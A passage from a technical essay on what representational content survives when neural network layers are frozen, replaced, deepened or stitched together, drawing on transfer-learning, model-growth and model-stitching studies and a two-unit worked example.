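One new unit cuts an existing region into at most two pieces, so n new units can multiply the number of regions by at most 2ⁿ. The actual number is usually far lower because many on/off codes are impossible. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example with two units, one that switches on when x + y exceeds −1 and another when x + y exceeds 0. The second can never be on while the first is off, so the two units make three regions instead of four.

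The rule holds only if the kept layers are frozen and regions are defined by which units are on, as they are in the codes. Fine-tuning the kept layers can move their boundaries and merge regions. The definition matters when, for example, the added layers give z₂ a weight of zero. The unit still switches at h₁ = h₂, so the codes on the two sides still differ, but the switch no longer affects the network's output. If a region were instead defined as the largest area in which the whole network is a single affine map, the two regions would have merged. Codes record every switch in the kept layers, including those that no longer affect the output, which is a serious drawback in a vehicle meant to carry content.

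Final decision regions follow no such rule. Suppose the network that ends in z₁ and z₂ originally sorted pictures into the four kinds, and consider what a new output layer can do with these two numbers:

- If it checks only whether z₁ is above zero, it merges the four regions into two, red and blue.
- If it checks whether z₁ is above 0.2, it also moves the boundary between them from h₁ + h₂ = 1 to h₁ + h₂ = 1.2.
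- If it uses two thresholds for z₁, such as 0.2 and 0.7, it splits the old red regions, perhaps into pale and deep red.

The mycologist's extra layer for "edible" and "poisonous" merges regions in this way, but it does not change the twelve decision regions of the layer below. Whether the distinction between two poisonous species "survived" therefore depends on which layer's output one counts. The two answers are compatible here because the distinction survives in the species classifier inside the new network but is lost in the output of the network as a whole.

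Added layers, unlike replacement layers, are also limited to what the old network outputs. Suppose the kept network is only a colour detector, ending in z₁. Both red pictures then give 0.5 and both blue ones give 0, so no layers added on top can sort the pictures by shape, although the points from H still contain everything needed to do so. With T removed, a single new output unit is enough, as receiver B shows. Content that depends on being usable may therefore survive when the later layers are replaced but not when layers are added on top of them, even though adding layers keeps more of the old network.

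### Regions that H makes and regions that T makes

All the boundaries so far lie in H's output space, and the layers after the cut draw them. H has ReLUs of its own, which draw boundaries in its input space. To see both kinds, suppose each picture comes as two numbers, r for redness (0 for blue, 1 for red) and s for squareness (0 for a circle, 1 for a square). This H produces exactly the four points in the table:

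h₁ = ReLU(0.1 + 0.5r + 0.3s) and h₂ = ReLU(0.4 + 0.5r − 0.3s)

H's own boundaries are the lines in the plane of r and s where one of these units switches. They depend only on H's weights, so changing the later layers can't move them, and in this sense the regions that H makes survive every transplant.

This is of very little use in the example, because both units are on for all four pictures. All four pictures therefore lie in one region, so H's regions carry no information about colour or shape, although H's points carry 2 bits in total about the two.

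T's boundaries also appear in the input plane when traced back through H. A's line becomes r = 0.5 and B's becomes s = 0.5, and each bends where H's units switch. For example, h₂ switches off on A's boundary when s is above about 2.17, and from there the boundary slants along 0.5r + 0.3s = 0.9. A picture of the whole network's regions in its input space therefore mixes boundaries that survive a transplant with boundaries that don't. Computing the codes for H's units alone separates them. After a transplant with frozen layers, these codes should be identical for every old input. If they aren't, something in H has changed, which can happen even with frozen weights if a normalisation layer keeps updating its running averages.

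Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, counted the regions that small image encoders make in their input space. An encoder here is the part of the network that turns an image into a list of features, so it plays the role of H. Some of their encoders learned from labels. The others were self-supervised, which here means that training made the features of two altered versions of one image more alike. A flat slice through the input space, fixed by three images from different classes, kept the counting manageable. These are some of the results for handwritten digits:

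| Training method | Uses labels | Regions in the slice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Yes | 12,817 | 88.0% |
| SupCon | Yes | 11,349 | 85.6% |
| SimCLR | No | 4,297 | 83.5% |
| MoCo | No | 8,731 | 66.4% |
| SimSiam | No | 3,653 | 79.2% |
| BYOL | No | 3,730 | 67.7% |

Muthivhi and van Zyl conclude that self-supervised encoders need far fewer regions for comparable accuracy, and that such measures can reliably indicate a representation's quality. SimCLR, which has a third of the classifier's regions and is 4.5 points less accurate, gives some support to the first conclusion. The second is hard to reconcile with the table. SimSiam and BYOL have nearly the same number of regions but differ in accuracy by more than 11 points, and MoCo has twice as many regions as SimCLR but is much less accurate. Sattelberg and colleagues also found that they could group a network's regions and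 keep much of its accuracy, which suggests that many of the boundaries contribute little to accuracy. A single slice through three images may also be unrepresentative.

So H's regions certainly survive, but we can infer little about content from that. Two encoders can have the same number of regions and differ greatly in what a later layer can extract from them.

The same experiments show what happens when the weights in H can change. Self-supervised training can collapse, meaning the encoder gives nearly the same features for every image. SimSiam prevents this with an extra part called a prediction head. When Muthivhi and van Zyl removed it, regions merged until only around 5% of the original number were left after about 150 training steps. The spread of the features, a more common warning sign, did not begin its steady decline until about step 400. Merging on this scale is impossible while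 H is frozen, whatever layers are added on top. If a fine-tuned encoder has lost most of its regions, the fine-tuning caused the loss, not the new layers as such.

The regions that T makes depend on where one cuts the network. Black and colleagues drew a slice through the input space of a late layer of InceptionV1, showing the boundaries that all the later layers make there. The slice passed through the points for images of a banana, a coffee cup and a projector, and was already crowded with regions. They note that a cut at an earlier layer would have produced many more, since more ReLUs would then lie after the cut. In another slice of the same space, the boundaries were densest in the area between the three images, which fits their comparison of image classes. Replacing the later layers removes these boundaries and whatever they contributed to separating the three images, but doesn't change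 the distances between the three points.

### Inserting a layer that changes nothing

An extreme case is a new layer that passes on exactly what it receives, such as two ReLU units between H and receiver A that compute ReLU(h₁) and ReLU(h₂). Since H's outputs are never negative, ReLU(h) = h, so every point stays where it is and A gives the same answer as before for every input.

The new units' boundaries lie along the axes, at the edge of the area that H's outputs can occupy. Each new unit is on exactly when the corresponding unit of H is on, so the new digits repeat old ones and no region of the input space splits. Clusters, distances and decision regions stay the same, so an identity layer preserves content that depends on any combination of them.

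Engineers have used this trick for a long time. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, wanted to enlarge a trained image classifier without starting again. Their method for adding depth inserts a layer whose weight matrix is the identity matrix, and it works for any activation function φ that satisfies

φ(Iφ(v)) = φ(v)

for every list of numbers v, where I is the identity matrix. In words, applying the function a second time must change nothing. ReLU satisfies this. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that older networks used, does not, because it turns 0 into 0.5 and then 0.5 into about 0.62.

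Earlier methods added layers with random weights, so the network performed badly until training adapted them. With identity layers, the deeper network starts out exactly as good as the old one, so engineers can safely train all of its weights from the first step. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, a network deepened this way reached good accuracy much faster than the same architecture trained from random weights. A larger version reached 78.5% accuracy on the validation images, a record at the time.

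*Net2Net* also includes a method for adding units to a layer, which preserves the function but not every vehicle. It can widen H by copying the second unit, so that the red square becomes (0.9, 0.6, 0.6), and halving the weights that lead out of both copies. The classifier's answers stay the same, but the distances between points change. The red square and the blue circle were 0.82 apart, as were the red circle and the blue square. After the copying, the distances are 0.85 and 1.15. Laakso and Cottrell's correlation between the old and new distances is about 0.92 instead of 1. Anyone who takes distances to be the vehicle has to say either that the content of these points changed although the network's behavior did not, or that only some of the distances matter.

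### Deepening trained language models

A transformer layer, the kind that language models use, adds its result to its input, so that Y = X + F(X). This makes an identity layer easy to build, whatever the activation function, because setting the last weights inside F to zero makes F(X) zero and leaves Y = X. *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (2025) lists layers with all their weights set to zero among the ways to add depth, but notes that they cannot learn. In such a layer, each weight's gradient, which training uses to adjust the weight, includes a factor of zero. If only the last weights are zero, they still receive a gradient and the layer can start to learn.

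Yano, Suzuki and Watanabe (2026), in *Adapting Text LLMs to Speech via Multimodal Depth Up-Scaling*, used such layers to teach two small text models to transcribe speech. They froze the original layers, inserted new ones amounting to a quarter of the original number, and trained the new ones on 48,000 hours of English speech. Then they measured how much of the models' ability on eight text benchmarks was left. Before the speech training, the average scores were 56.8% for the smaller model and 69.0% for the larger. The table gives the change in percentage points:

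| What they trained | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| All the original weights | −22.2 | −32.6 |
| Low-rank additions to the original weights (LoRA) | −22.0 | −35.7 |
| New layers in the upper half | −0.9 | −2.7 |
| New layers spread evenly | −1.9 | −8.3 |
| New layers in the lower half | −5.8 | −10.5 |

The new layers start as identities, but once trained, they move the points that the layers above them receive. If they are in the upper half of the model, the lower half processes text exactly as it did before, whereas if they are in the lower half, most of the frozen layers receive inputs that they were never trained on. The results fit this, though text scores are an indirect measure and Yano and colleagues did not test what any particular activation represented. LoRA also leaves the original weights frozen, but it adds a trained change to what they compute, and in these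 tests it preserved text ability no better than changing the weights themselves.

Removing the new layers restores the original model exactly, so the old layers kept their ability to process text in the deepened model. They did worse because the new layers altered their input. This is a problem for the view that a layer's content is in its weights alone, since the same frozen layer works well or badly depending on what comes before it.

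Starting an inserted layer as an exact identity seems to matter less than one might expect. For one type of layer, Yano and colleagues compared an exact identity with a version that had some random weights. The exact identity did slightly better, with 2.3% of words wrong on clean speech against 2.5%, and a loss of 6.8 points on text against 7.0.

Many engineers deepen a model by stacking, which places a copy of some trained layers on top of the originals. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) notes that stacking does not preserve the function but works well in practice. The two-unit example shows how it could fail. Suppose a layer between H and receiver B swaps the two activations, and B has learned to classify a point as a square when the second is larger. A copy of the swapping layer swaps them back, so B now classifies every square as a circle. Receiver A would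 be unaffected, because h₁ + h₂ is the same in either order. Copying a layer can therefore disrupt one content at a cut and leave another intact.

Builders of large models reduce this risk by choosing which layers to copy and by training further afterwards. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a model that grew to 48 layers when its developers duplicated layers 7 to 29, which they chose after measuring how much each layer changed the activations. They then trained it further in two stages, the first meant to stabilise the model after the expansion. *UpLoop* (2026) presents a method that grows a model in steps during its initial training. To go from 12 layers to 24, for example, it would keep the first three and the last three and use three copies of the six in between. At the moment of growth, the first nine layers of the new model compute exactly what the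 first nine of the old one did, and the last three receive points that have been through the middle block three times instead of once. The three copies then train independently.

Some methods average neighbouring layers instead of copying one. Cao, Wang and Aletras (2025), in *Progressive Depth Up-scaling via Optimal Transport*, object that this ignores the order of the units. If the fifth unit in one layer has the same function as the twelfth in the next, averaging unit by unit mixes unrelated functions. Their method matches the units before combining the layers.

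*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) offers some evidence on the long-run effects of growth. It recounts that the second half of an ordinary transformer's layers contributes much less to the final output than the first half, and finds that models grown by repeatedly duplicating middle layers use their later layers more effectively. The grown models also develop blocks in the middle of the network that can be reordered, with each layer in a block taking a particular role in a repeating cycle. *From Growing to Looping* finds the same step-by-step refinement in models that run one set of layers several times. Training after growth thus gives the copied layers distinct roles that reflect how the model grew, so the original layers' content at the moment of copying is a poor guide to what the copies represent at the end.

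### What survives each move

The table gives the result for each definition of a vehicle at a cut after H. It assumes that H is frozen and that the test inputs are the same before and after. For added layers, it also assumes that T is frozen. The entries for an identity layer hold only until training changes that layer.

| Vehicle | New layers replace T | New layers follow T | An identity layer goes in after H |
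|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of points | Groups of points stay, but their content may change with the new outputs | Groups of points stay, but their content may change with the new outputs | Groups and content stay |
| Distances between points | Stay, whether or not the new layers use them | Stay, whether or not the new layers use them | Stay |
| Decision regions | Go, and the new layers draw others | May split, merge or move at the new output, but stay the same at T's own output | Stay |
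| Activation regions that H makes in the input space | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Activation regions that later layers make in H's output space | Go, and the new layers draw others (none if they are linear) | May split but never merge | Those that contain points stay |
| Pattern of activations with information and use (Harding) | Information stays, but use needs a new test | Information stays, but the final output may no longer depend on it | Information and use stay |

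## Moving early layers and training new later layers

Freezing H keeps every point at the cut where it was, but we can't infer from that alone how well a new T will do with those points. We have to train the new layers and measure their accuracy, and that accuracy means little without other networks to compare it with.

### Setting up the comparison

To find out what the old layers represent, the mycologist should freeze them, since a fine-tuned H may succeed because of something it learned from the mushroom data.

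People often choose the cut by trial. Dukler, Achille and colleagues (2023), in *Your representations are in the network*, attached small trainable modules to many layers of a frozen image model and trained them in parallel. The middle and later layers usually gave the best results, and for many tasks the results depended heavily on finding the right layer. It also isn't obvious which side of the cut to freeze. For continued pre-training of language models, *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow* (2026) favours training the early layers and freezing the late ones, on the grounds that evidence about the task builds up in the late layers while the early ones respond more to changes in their weights. An experiment that does this tests what T carries rather than what H carries.

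These are the most useful comparison networks:

| Comparison network | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Every layer starts from random weights and trains on the new task | Whether the new task's data were enough without the old training |
| H has random weights and stays frozen, and only T trains | Whether any H with this architecture would do |
| H keeps its old task but gets a new T | How much accuracy the cut itself costs |
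| T works without H, or with one small layer in its place | Whether T does most of the work |

A pre-trained H may also help just because it adds layers of a suitable kind. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) controls for this by inserting an image encoder with random, trainable weights, which separates the effect of the architecture from that of the pre-trained weights. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) crosses two architectures with two kinds of starting weights, pre-trained and random. A pre-trained vision transformer gave 97.0% success on robot tasks, 14.9 points more than the next best encoder. A pre-trained convolutional network of about the same size gave only 74.5%, so at least one encoder with random starting weights must have beaten it. (The two pre-trained encoders had also learned from different data in different ways, so architecture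 may not explain the gap between them.)

The crudest control is to remove H altogether. *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024) takes forecasting systems built around a language model and either deletes the model or replaces it with a single small, randomly initialized layer. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence on such systems as mixed and cites one ablation study in which accuracy stayed the same or improved without the language model. It also warns that if engineers also change the preprocessing or the tuning budget, they are testing a different system.

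### ImageNet in two halves

In 2014, Yosinski and colleagues divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two tasks, A and B, with 500 classes and about 645,000 images each. The tasks were similar, since each half would contain, for example, about six or seven of the 13 kinds of cat. They trained an eight-layer network on each task. Then, for every n from 1 to 7, they put new layers on top of the first n layers of a trained network and trained the result on task B. They made four kinds of network this way:

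- BnB has frozen layers from the network for B, so the layers go back to their own task under a new top.
- AnB has frozen layers from the network for A.
- BnB⁺ and AnB⁺ are the same two networks with fine-tuning in place of freezing.

They also ran everything in the other direction, from B to A.

A network trained on B in the ordinary way classified 62.5% of the validation images correctly. The loss from using A's layers can be split into two parts:

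base − AnB = (base − BnB) + (BnB − AnB)

The first bracket is the cost of separating the layers from their old top, and the second is the cost of their having learned a different task. If the three accuracies were 62%, 58% and 55%, for example, the cut would account for four points and the change of task for three. The actual results went like this:

| Layers copied (n) | Own layers put back (BnB) | Other task's layers (AnB) | Larger cause of loss in AnB |
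|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | No loss | Almost no loss | None to speak of |
| 3 | Some loss | Slight loss | The cut |
| 4 or 5 | Largest loss | Clear loss | The cut |
| 6 or 7 | Nearly no loss | Clear loss | The change of task |

The change of task matters most near the output because the later layers have specialised in the old classes. With seven layers copied, AnB was about 8 points below the base network. BnB had almost recovered at that depth, so nearly all of the drop came from specialisation. Each network took nine and a half days to train on one GPU, so there were few runs per layer, and small differences between neighbouring layers may not mean much. Yosinski and colleagues claim near-perfect transfer of the first two layers only for these two similar tasks. *Rethinking Two Consensuses of the Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) found poor transfer from the first two layers in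 nearly all of its comparisons.

Yosinski and colleagues made the tasks less alike by putting 551 classes of man-made things in one and 449 natural classes in the other. The drop in accuracy with seven copied layers then grew to 25 points. They report no BnB networks for this split, so it is unclear how much of that drop came from separating the copied layers from the later layers they were trained with. Layers from the distant task still did better than random ones. Accuracy fell quickly with one or two random frozen layers and was close to chance with three or more. At least one of those random-layer networks never converged, so other training settings might have improved its accuracy.

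Fine-tuning removed the loss in BnB⁺. More surprisingly, AnB⁺ beat the base network by 1.6 points on average, and by 2.1 points with at least five copied layers. Longer training doesn't explain this, because BnB⁺ trained for as long and was on average 1.4 points worse than AnB⁺. Something from task A survived a full round of retraining on B, though this result alone doesn't show whether that was useful features or only a better starting point for training.

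### When layers do badly in their own network

The strangest result is that BnB with four or five copied layers is less accurate than the original network. The images, labels and frozen layers are unchanged, so each image still maps to the same point at the cut. The old T correctly classified 62.5% of the images from these points, so they contain enough information for that accuracy. The new T has the same architecture and could in principle end up with the same weights, but training didn't find them or any others that work as well.

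Yosinski and colleagues call this fragile co-adaptation. While the original network trained, neighbouring layers adjusted to each other. Layer 4 might have come to represent fur through a delicate balance among thirty units because layer 5 was developing the matching weights at the same time. When a new layer 5 is added, training has to find those weights without layer 4 adjusting too. The problem should disappear near the output, because with seven layers copied only one remains to train, and it did. Fitting a single output layer to fixed inputs is much easier, with no poor local solutions for training to get stuck in.

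This directly affects vehicles that depend on T. If accuracy falls by three points, at least three in every hundred images now fall in a decision region for a different class, although their points in H's output space haven't moved. The true number may be much higher, because the new network can get some images right that the old one got wrong. For the same reason, equal accuracy wouldn't show that the regions were the same. Shea's clusters include only correctly classified inputs, so their membership changes as well. Content fixed by later use may therefore change even when the task stays the same, because the same labels can go with different regions.

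The distances between points and the regions that H makes are unchanged, so an account based on those implies that the content didn't change. Even among accounts that rely on T, someone who takes content from the output labels could reasonably say that it survived with a little damage, because the network kept most of its accuracy and the new layers used the points for the same 500 classes.

The learning rate could also explain the drop in performance. Yosinski and colleagues describe a single learning-rate schedule for their networks, and one that suits eight trainable layers may not suit four. Fine-tuning would fix that problem too, so the recovery of BnB⁺ doesn't rule it out. More recent evidence for co-adaptation is limited. *Decoding Dynamic Visual Experience from Calcium Imaging via Cell-Pattern-Aware Pretraining* (2025) describes a model that reconstructs visual scenes from recordings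 of neurons. Freezing only the early, middle or late part of its pre-trained encoder ruined the fine detail, whereas freezing the whole encoder preserved more of the scene. That is consistent with the layers depending on one another, but the comparison rests on example images from one model.

### What a good score shows

Suppose a transplant with a frozen H does well and beats the controls. For a label C and new later layers T′,

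I(C; T′(H(x))) ≤ I(C; H(x))

where I is mutual information. T′ can't add information about an image that H(x) lacks, so a good score shows that the information was at the cut and that a T′ of this kind, trained in this way, can use it.

A high score doesn't show that the old vehicles are still there, because training T′ draws new regions until the score is good. In the two-unit example, Receiver B sorted squares from circles perfectly using points from a network whose own output layer sorted by colour, and none of the colour regions remained. A high score shows that the points allow useful regions, which is a fact about H and the new task, but it shows very little about the regions that the old T drew.

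A bad score is just as hard to interpret, because T′ may be the cause. Dukler and colleagues found that one small attention module, with 1.3% of the parameters of the frozen vision transformer it was attached to, matched full fine-tuning on average over 11 classification tasks, while linear classifiers on the same kind of frozen model did worse. The frozen model already had the information, but a linear layer on averaged activations couldn't extract it. A more powerful T′ creates the opposite problem, because it can compute more of the answer itself. At the extreme, T′ could be a whole network working from the raw pixels, and a good score would not be due to H.

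### Frozen language models and other kinds of data

The most extreme transplants give a frozen network a type of input it has never had. In *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze GPT-2's attention and feedforward layers and used the model to classify images and proteins and to solve puzzles with bits and numbers. They trained a new input layer before the frozen layers, a new output layer after them, the position embeddings and some scaling parameters, which together made up about 0.09% of the weights.

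The frozen GPT-2 appeared to match transformers trained in full on each task. On ListOps, a test of nested operations on lists of digits, it scored 38.4% against 38% for the fully trained transformer. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it scored 72.1% against 70.3%, but the frozen model had 36 layers and the trained one had three. A frozen model with 12 layers scored 68.2%.

Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, found a more serious problem. Lu and colleagues had used a learning rate of 0.001 for nearly everything, which is just below the point where full training of GPT-2 breaks down. Rothermel and colleagues tried rates from 0.000001 to 0.01, chose the best for each network on separate validation data, and ran everything three times. These are their accuracies in per cent:

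| GPT-2's inner layers | ListOps | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, one pixel per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, frozen | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Pre-trained, frozen | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Random, trainable | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Pre-trained, trainable | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

These results contradict the claim that frozen layers match full training, but they support the weaker claim that text pre-training helps a frozen network, as it did on all four tasks. On handwritten digits, tuning shrank the gap between pre-trained and random frozen layers from the 6.3 points Lu and colleagues had found to half a point. On the pixel-by-pixel task, it widened the gap from 2.5 points to 10.5.

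Part of what transferred from text to photographs may just be the scale of GPT-2's weights. The contents of its old clusters are an unlikely explanation, since a photograph of a frog has no obvious place among them. Lu and colleagues gave a random network the same mean and spread of weights in each layer as GPT-2. This recovered 3.1 of the 4.1 points that pre-training had added on ListOps and 5.5 of the 6.3 on digits, but on CIFAR-10 it did worse than ordinary random weights. So on ListOps and digits, most of the benefit required nothing from GPT-2 beyond these means and spreads. However, this control used the same untuned learning rate, so the exact shares are doubtful.

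Luo and Shen (2026) repeated the idea with newer models in *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, training image classifiers that started from either a language model's weights or random ones. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, GPT-2's weights raised test accuracy from 58.0% to 60.4%, and those of the larger Llama-3.2-1B raised it from 49.3% to 64.7%. Without pre-training, the larger model did much worse than GPT-2, which suggests that its training from scratch went badly. The second gain may therefore overstate the benefit of pre-training. Luo and Shen used identical training conditions for both starting points, so the objection about learning rates applies here too. They also report that freezing some of the language model's layers sometimes worked better than adapting all of them.

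Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, kept the weights frozen and used better controls. The model was Gemma 4 31B, an openly released language model that Bektursun states was pre-trained only on text. In one experiment, a single frozen layer with small trainable parts around it controlled a robot in a task with cubes. It succeeded 60% of the time on average, compared with about 1% for the same layer with random weights. Gemma's unusual attention scaling makes random weights behave especially badly, so Bektursun also tried a random layer with standard scaling, which scored 0% in its only run. The 60% is an average of three runs, two of which peaked at 96% and 88% while the third collapsed to 0%. A published method designed for such tasks reaches 74%.

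Six frozen Gemma layers also did well on some bit tasks and badly on others. When recalling a stored item from a cue, they got 5% of the bits wrong, compared with 44% for a small transformer trained from scratch. The small transformer did better at copying bit strings, with 7% wrong compared with 19%, and it outperformed the Gemma layers by a factor of 25 on a bracket-matching task.

Bektursun then looked for the part of the frozen layer that mattered. One attention head, which in English sentences attends strongly to earlier occurrences of the same word, seemed important to the robot's performance. Switching it off cut success from 63% to 10%, while switching off a comparison head cut it to 47%. Across five retrained robots, the difference between the two heads' effects was smaller but always in the same direction. But three other heads in the layer mattered even more, and the layer's strongest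 word-matching heads tended to matter less. In the bit puzzles, Bektursun also copied such heads' activations from one input into the network while it processed another. The network never gave the first input's answer more often than chance. These experiments show that a frozen operation can be useful for new data, but they give no evidence that any vehicle kept its content.

### An encoder trained under borrowed layers

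All these experiments involved training new layers after the move. Vision-language models offer a case without that training. Such a model passes an image encoder's output to a language model. Engineers commonly keep the language model frozen and train a small connector between the two, a method that *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026) extends to a discrete-diffusion language model. Adapting the encoder takes a lot of compute when the language model is large, because every training step has to run through that model.

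In *Zero-Shot Vision Encoder Grafting via LLM Surrogates* (2025), Yue, Singla and colleagues trained a vision encoder attached to a smaller stand-in for Llama-3B. They first used Llama-3B's output layer to predict the next token from the activations at each of its 28 layers, and measured how far each prediction was from the final one. From about layer 16 on, the predictions for different texts converged steadily on the final ones. The stand-in therefore keeps the layers before that point and the last layer, and replaces the eleven in between with one trainable layer, the "translator". They trained the translator and a connector on instructions with and without images, froze the stand-in, and fine-tuned the encoder and connector while attached to it. Then they plugged the encoder and connector into the full Llama-3B without any more training.

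They built two other stand-ins for comparison. One replaced eleven early layers instead of eleven late ones. The other had the same structure as the main one, but they let more of its early layers train along with the translator. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two tests of questions about images:

| Encoder trained under | SEED-Bench, with the stand-in | SEED-Bench, with full Llama-3B | MMBench, with the stand-in | MMBench, with full Llama-3B |
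|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Llama-3B | – | 54.2 | – | 41.8 |
| Stand-in with original early layers | 53.2 | 53.1 | 45.4 | 47.4 |
| Stand-in with retrained early layers | 59.8 | 40.7 | 50.3 | 30.1 |
| Stand-in without most early layers | 25.8 | 25.3 | 0.6 | 9.2 |

The stand-in with retrained early layers scored best before the encoder was moved, but its scores then fell by about 20 points on each test. An encoder that works very well with one set of later layers can evidently work poorly with another, even if both sets have the same architecture up to the translator.

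Because the stand-in and the full model share their early layers, they compute exactly the same activations up to the translator for the same image and question. The translator began as a copy of the first of the eleven layers it replaced and was trained, partly on ordinary text, to do what all eleven did, so it probably processes those activations in much the same way. An encoder that works well with the translator should therefore also work well with the original layers. Retraining the early layers breaks this compatibility because the encoder adapts to layers that the full model doesn't have.

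The method also worked for Llama-70B, though the stand-in was still large, at 37 billion parameters, or about half the size of the full model. On SEED-Bench, the moved encoder scored 65.4%, compared with 59.8% for one trained under the full model and 63.6% when Yue and colleagues trained the language model itself. On GQA, another test of questions about images, it scored lowest of the three, with 51.9% against 54.4% and 62.4% respectively.

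No new layers could adapt to the encoder after this move, so its success is better evidence about vehicles than the mycologist's success would be. Any vehicle that depends only on the encoder and the shared layers is the same in both models. But during its own training, the encoder had already adapted to those shared layers, which make up most of the receiver. So this isn't a case of content that existed first and then survived an unfamiliar receiver.

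Without shared layers, results vary more with the receiver. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) tests frozen image encoders with two frozen language models, Llama-1B and Qwen-1.5B, training only a small connector each time. Its own encoder was the most accurate with both models on one of the tests, and the paper argues that a ranking that holds across two such different models reflects the image features themselves. Zeng and She (2026), in *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale*, ran a similar test with two robot-control models. The encoder with the lowest error in the smaller model came second in the larger one on one set of tasks and nearly tied with two others on another set. The connector had a much larger effect than these small differences. With the smaller model's original encoder, Zeng and She's connector raised the error by about half, while in the larger model it lowered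 the error by about half.

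## Joining two trained networks with a fitted layer

Yue and colleagues could move their encoder to the full Llama without further training because it had adapted to layers that both models shared. Separately trained networks share no layers. Even when two networks have the same architecture and training data, the same unit rarely has the same role in both, so one network's early layers almost never work directly with the other's later layers. Model stitching fits a small layer between the two and keeps everything else frozen. This is a stricter test than training new later layers, because the existing ones cannot adapt to their new input.

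### The procedure

The method comes from Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, and has five steps:

1. Take two trained networks, a sender A and a receiver B, and freeze all their weights.
2. Cut each network at one layer, keeping A's early layers, H_A, and B's later layers, T_B.
3. Insert a stitching layer S, so that the joined network computes T_B(S(H_A(x))).
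4. Train S and nothing else.
5. Measure how much worse the joined network does on new inputs than B did on its own.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, call the result of the last step the stitching penalty:

penalty = min over S of L(T_B ∘ S ∘ H_A) − L(T_B ∘ H_B)

L is the task error, and ∘ means that one function follows another. If B gets 10% of images wrong and the joined network gets 13% wrong, the penalty is 3 percentage points. A penalty of zero or less means the sender's layers work at least as well for the receiver as its own did. Training may not find the best S, so the true penalty can be smaller than the measured one.

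The fitted layer S has to be simple, because a large S could learn the task by itself. Most experiments use an affine map, but even this can be too big. A layer with 16 channels on a 32-by-32 grid has 16,384 activations, so an affine map between two layers of this size needs about 268 million parameters. A 1×1 convolution needs only 272, because it applies the same small affine map to the 16 channels at every grid position. In a transformer, S can apply the same affine map to every token. S can be restricted further by allowing only rotations and reflections, or by limiting its rank, which forces all the activations through a few directions.

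The choice of fitted layer determines which differences between networks count as superficial. A 1×1 convolution can mix channels but can't move information between positions in the image, so it couldn't undo a shuffling of the sender's grid positions. Bansal and colleagues also tried larger convolutions, up to 9×9, and the error hardly changed.

Most experimenters cut both networks at the same depth. If the two grids differ in size, S also has to enlarge or shrink one of them. The exact position of the cut can matter too. In related experiments on flipped and rotated images, Lenc and Vedaldi found a linear layer harder to train after a ReLU than before it, because activations after a ReLU can't be negative.

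There are two main ways to fit S, which Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, compare. Task-loss matching adjusts S by gradient descent until the joined network does as well as possible on the task. Direct matching ignores the task and T_B. One runs the same inputs through both networks and writes the sender's activations as the rows of a table X and the receiver's own activations as the rows of Y. The best linear map M is then the one that minimises

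‖XM − Y‖

which is the square root of the summed squared differences between all the entries. The least-squares solution is M = X⁺Y, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X. If no column of X is a combination of the others, X⁺ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ. Adding a column of ones to X supplies the bias. Direct matching needs no labels.

The stitched network should be compared with other baselines besides the receiver's own accuracy. Stitching in a sender with random weights shows how much S and T_B achieve without any learned early layers. Stitching a network to itself, or to another network trained in the same way, shows how much accuracy is lost through cutting and fitting, much as Yosinski and colleagues' BnB networks did for transplants. A linear probe on H_A shows how much one could achieve without the receiver.

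### What S does to the receiver's regions

Any region P in the receiver's activation space corresponds, in the sender's space, to the set of points that S sends into P:

S⁻¹(P) = {a : S(a) is in P}

This set exists even if S has no inverse, though it may be empty. Suppose S(a) = Ma + c and one of P's sides lies on w·z + b = 0. In the sender's space, that side lies on

(Mᵀw)·a + w·c + b = 0

which is also flat. An affine S can therefore shift, tilt and stretch the receiver's regions over the sender's points, but it can't bend a boundary or add one. This holds for activation regions and for decision regions.

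In the example with coloured shapes, H's own output layer sorted pictures by colour, while receiver B sorted them by shape, with its boundary at h₁ = h₂. Now join H to receiver B through S(h₁, h₂) = (h₁, 1 − h₂):

| Picture | Point from H | Point after S | Larger number after S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (0.9, 0.6) | (0.9, 0.4) | First |
| Red circle | (0.6, 0.9) | (0.6, 0.1) | First |
| Blue square | (0.4, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.9) | Second |
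| Blue circle | (0.1, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.6) | Second |

Receiver B now splits the pictures by colour, although its weights have not changed. Its condition, that the first number is larger, becomes h₁ > 1 − h₂ in H's space, or h₁ + h₂ > 1, which is the same boundary that H's old output layer used. By Azhar's rule, B's region where the first number is larger had the content "square" when B came directly after H, and now has the content "red".

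This S only reflects and shifts the points, so the distances between them stay the same, and so do the clusters. Someone who identifies vehicles with distances would conclude that S preserved everything, while someone who identifies them with the receiver's decision regions would conclude that their content changed completely.

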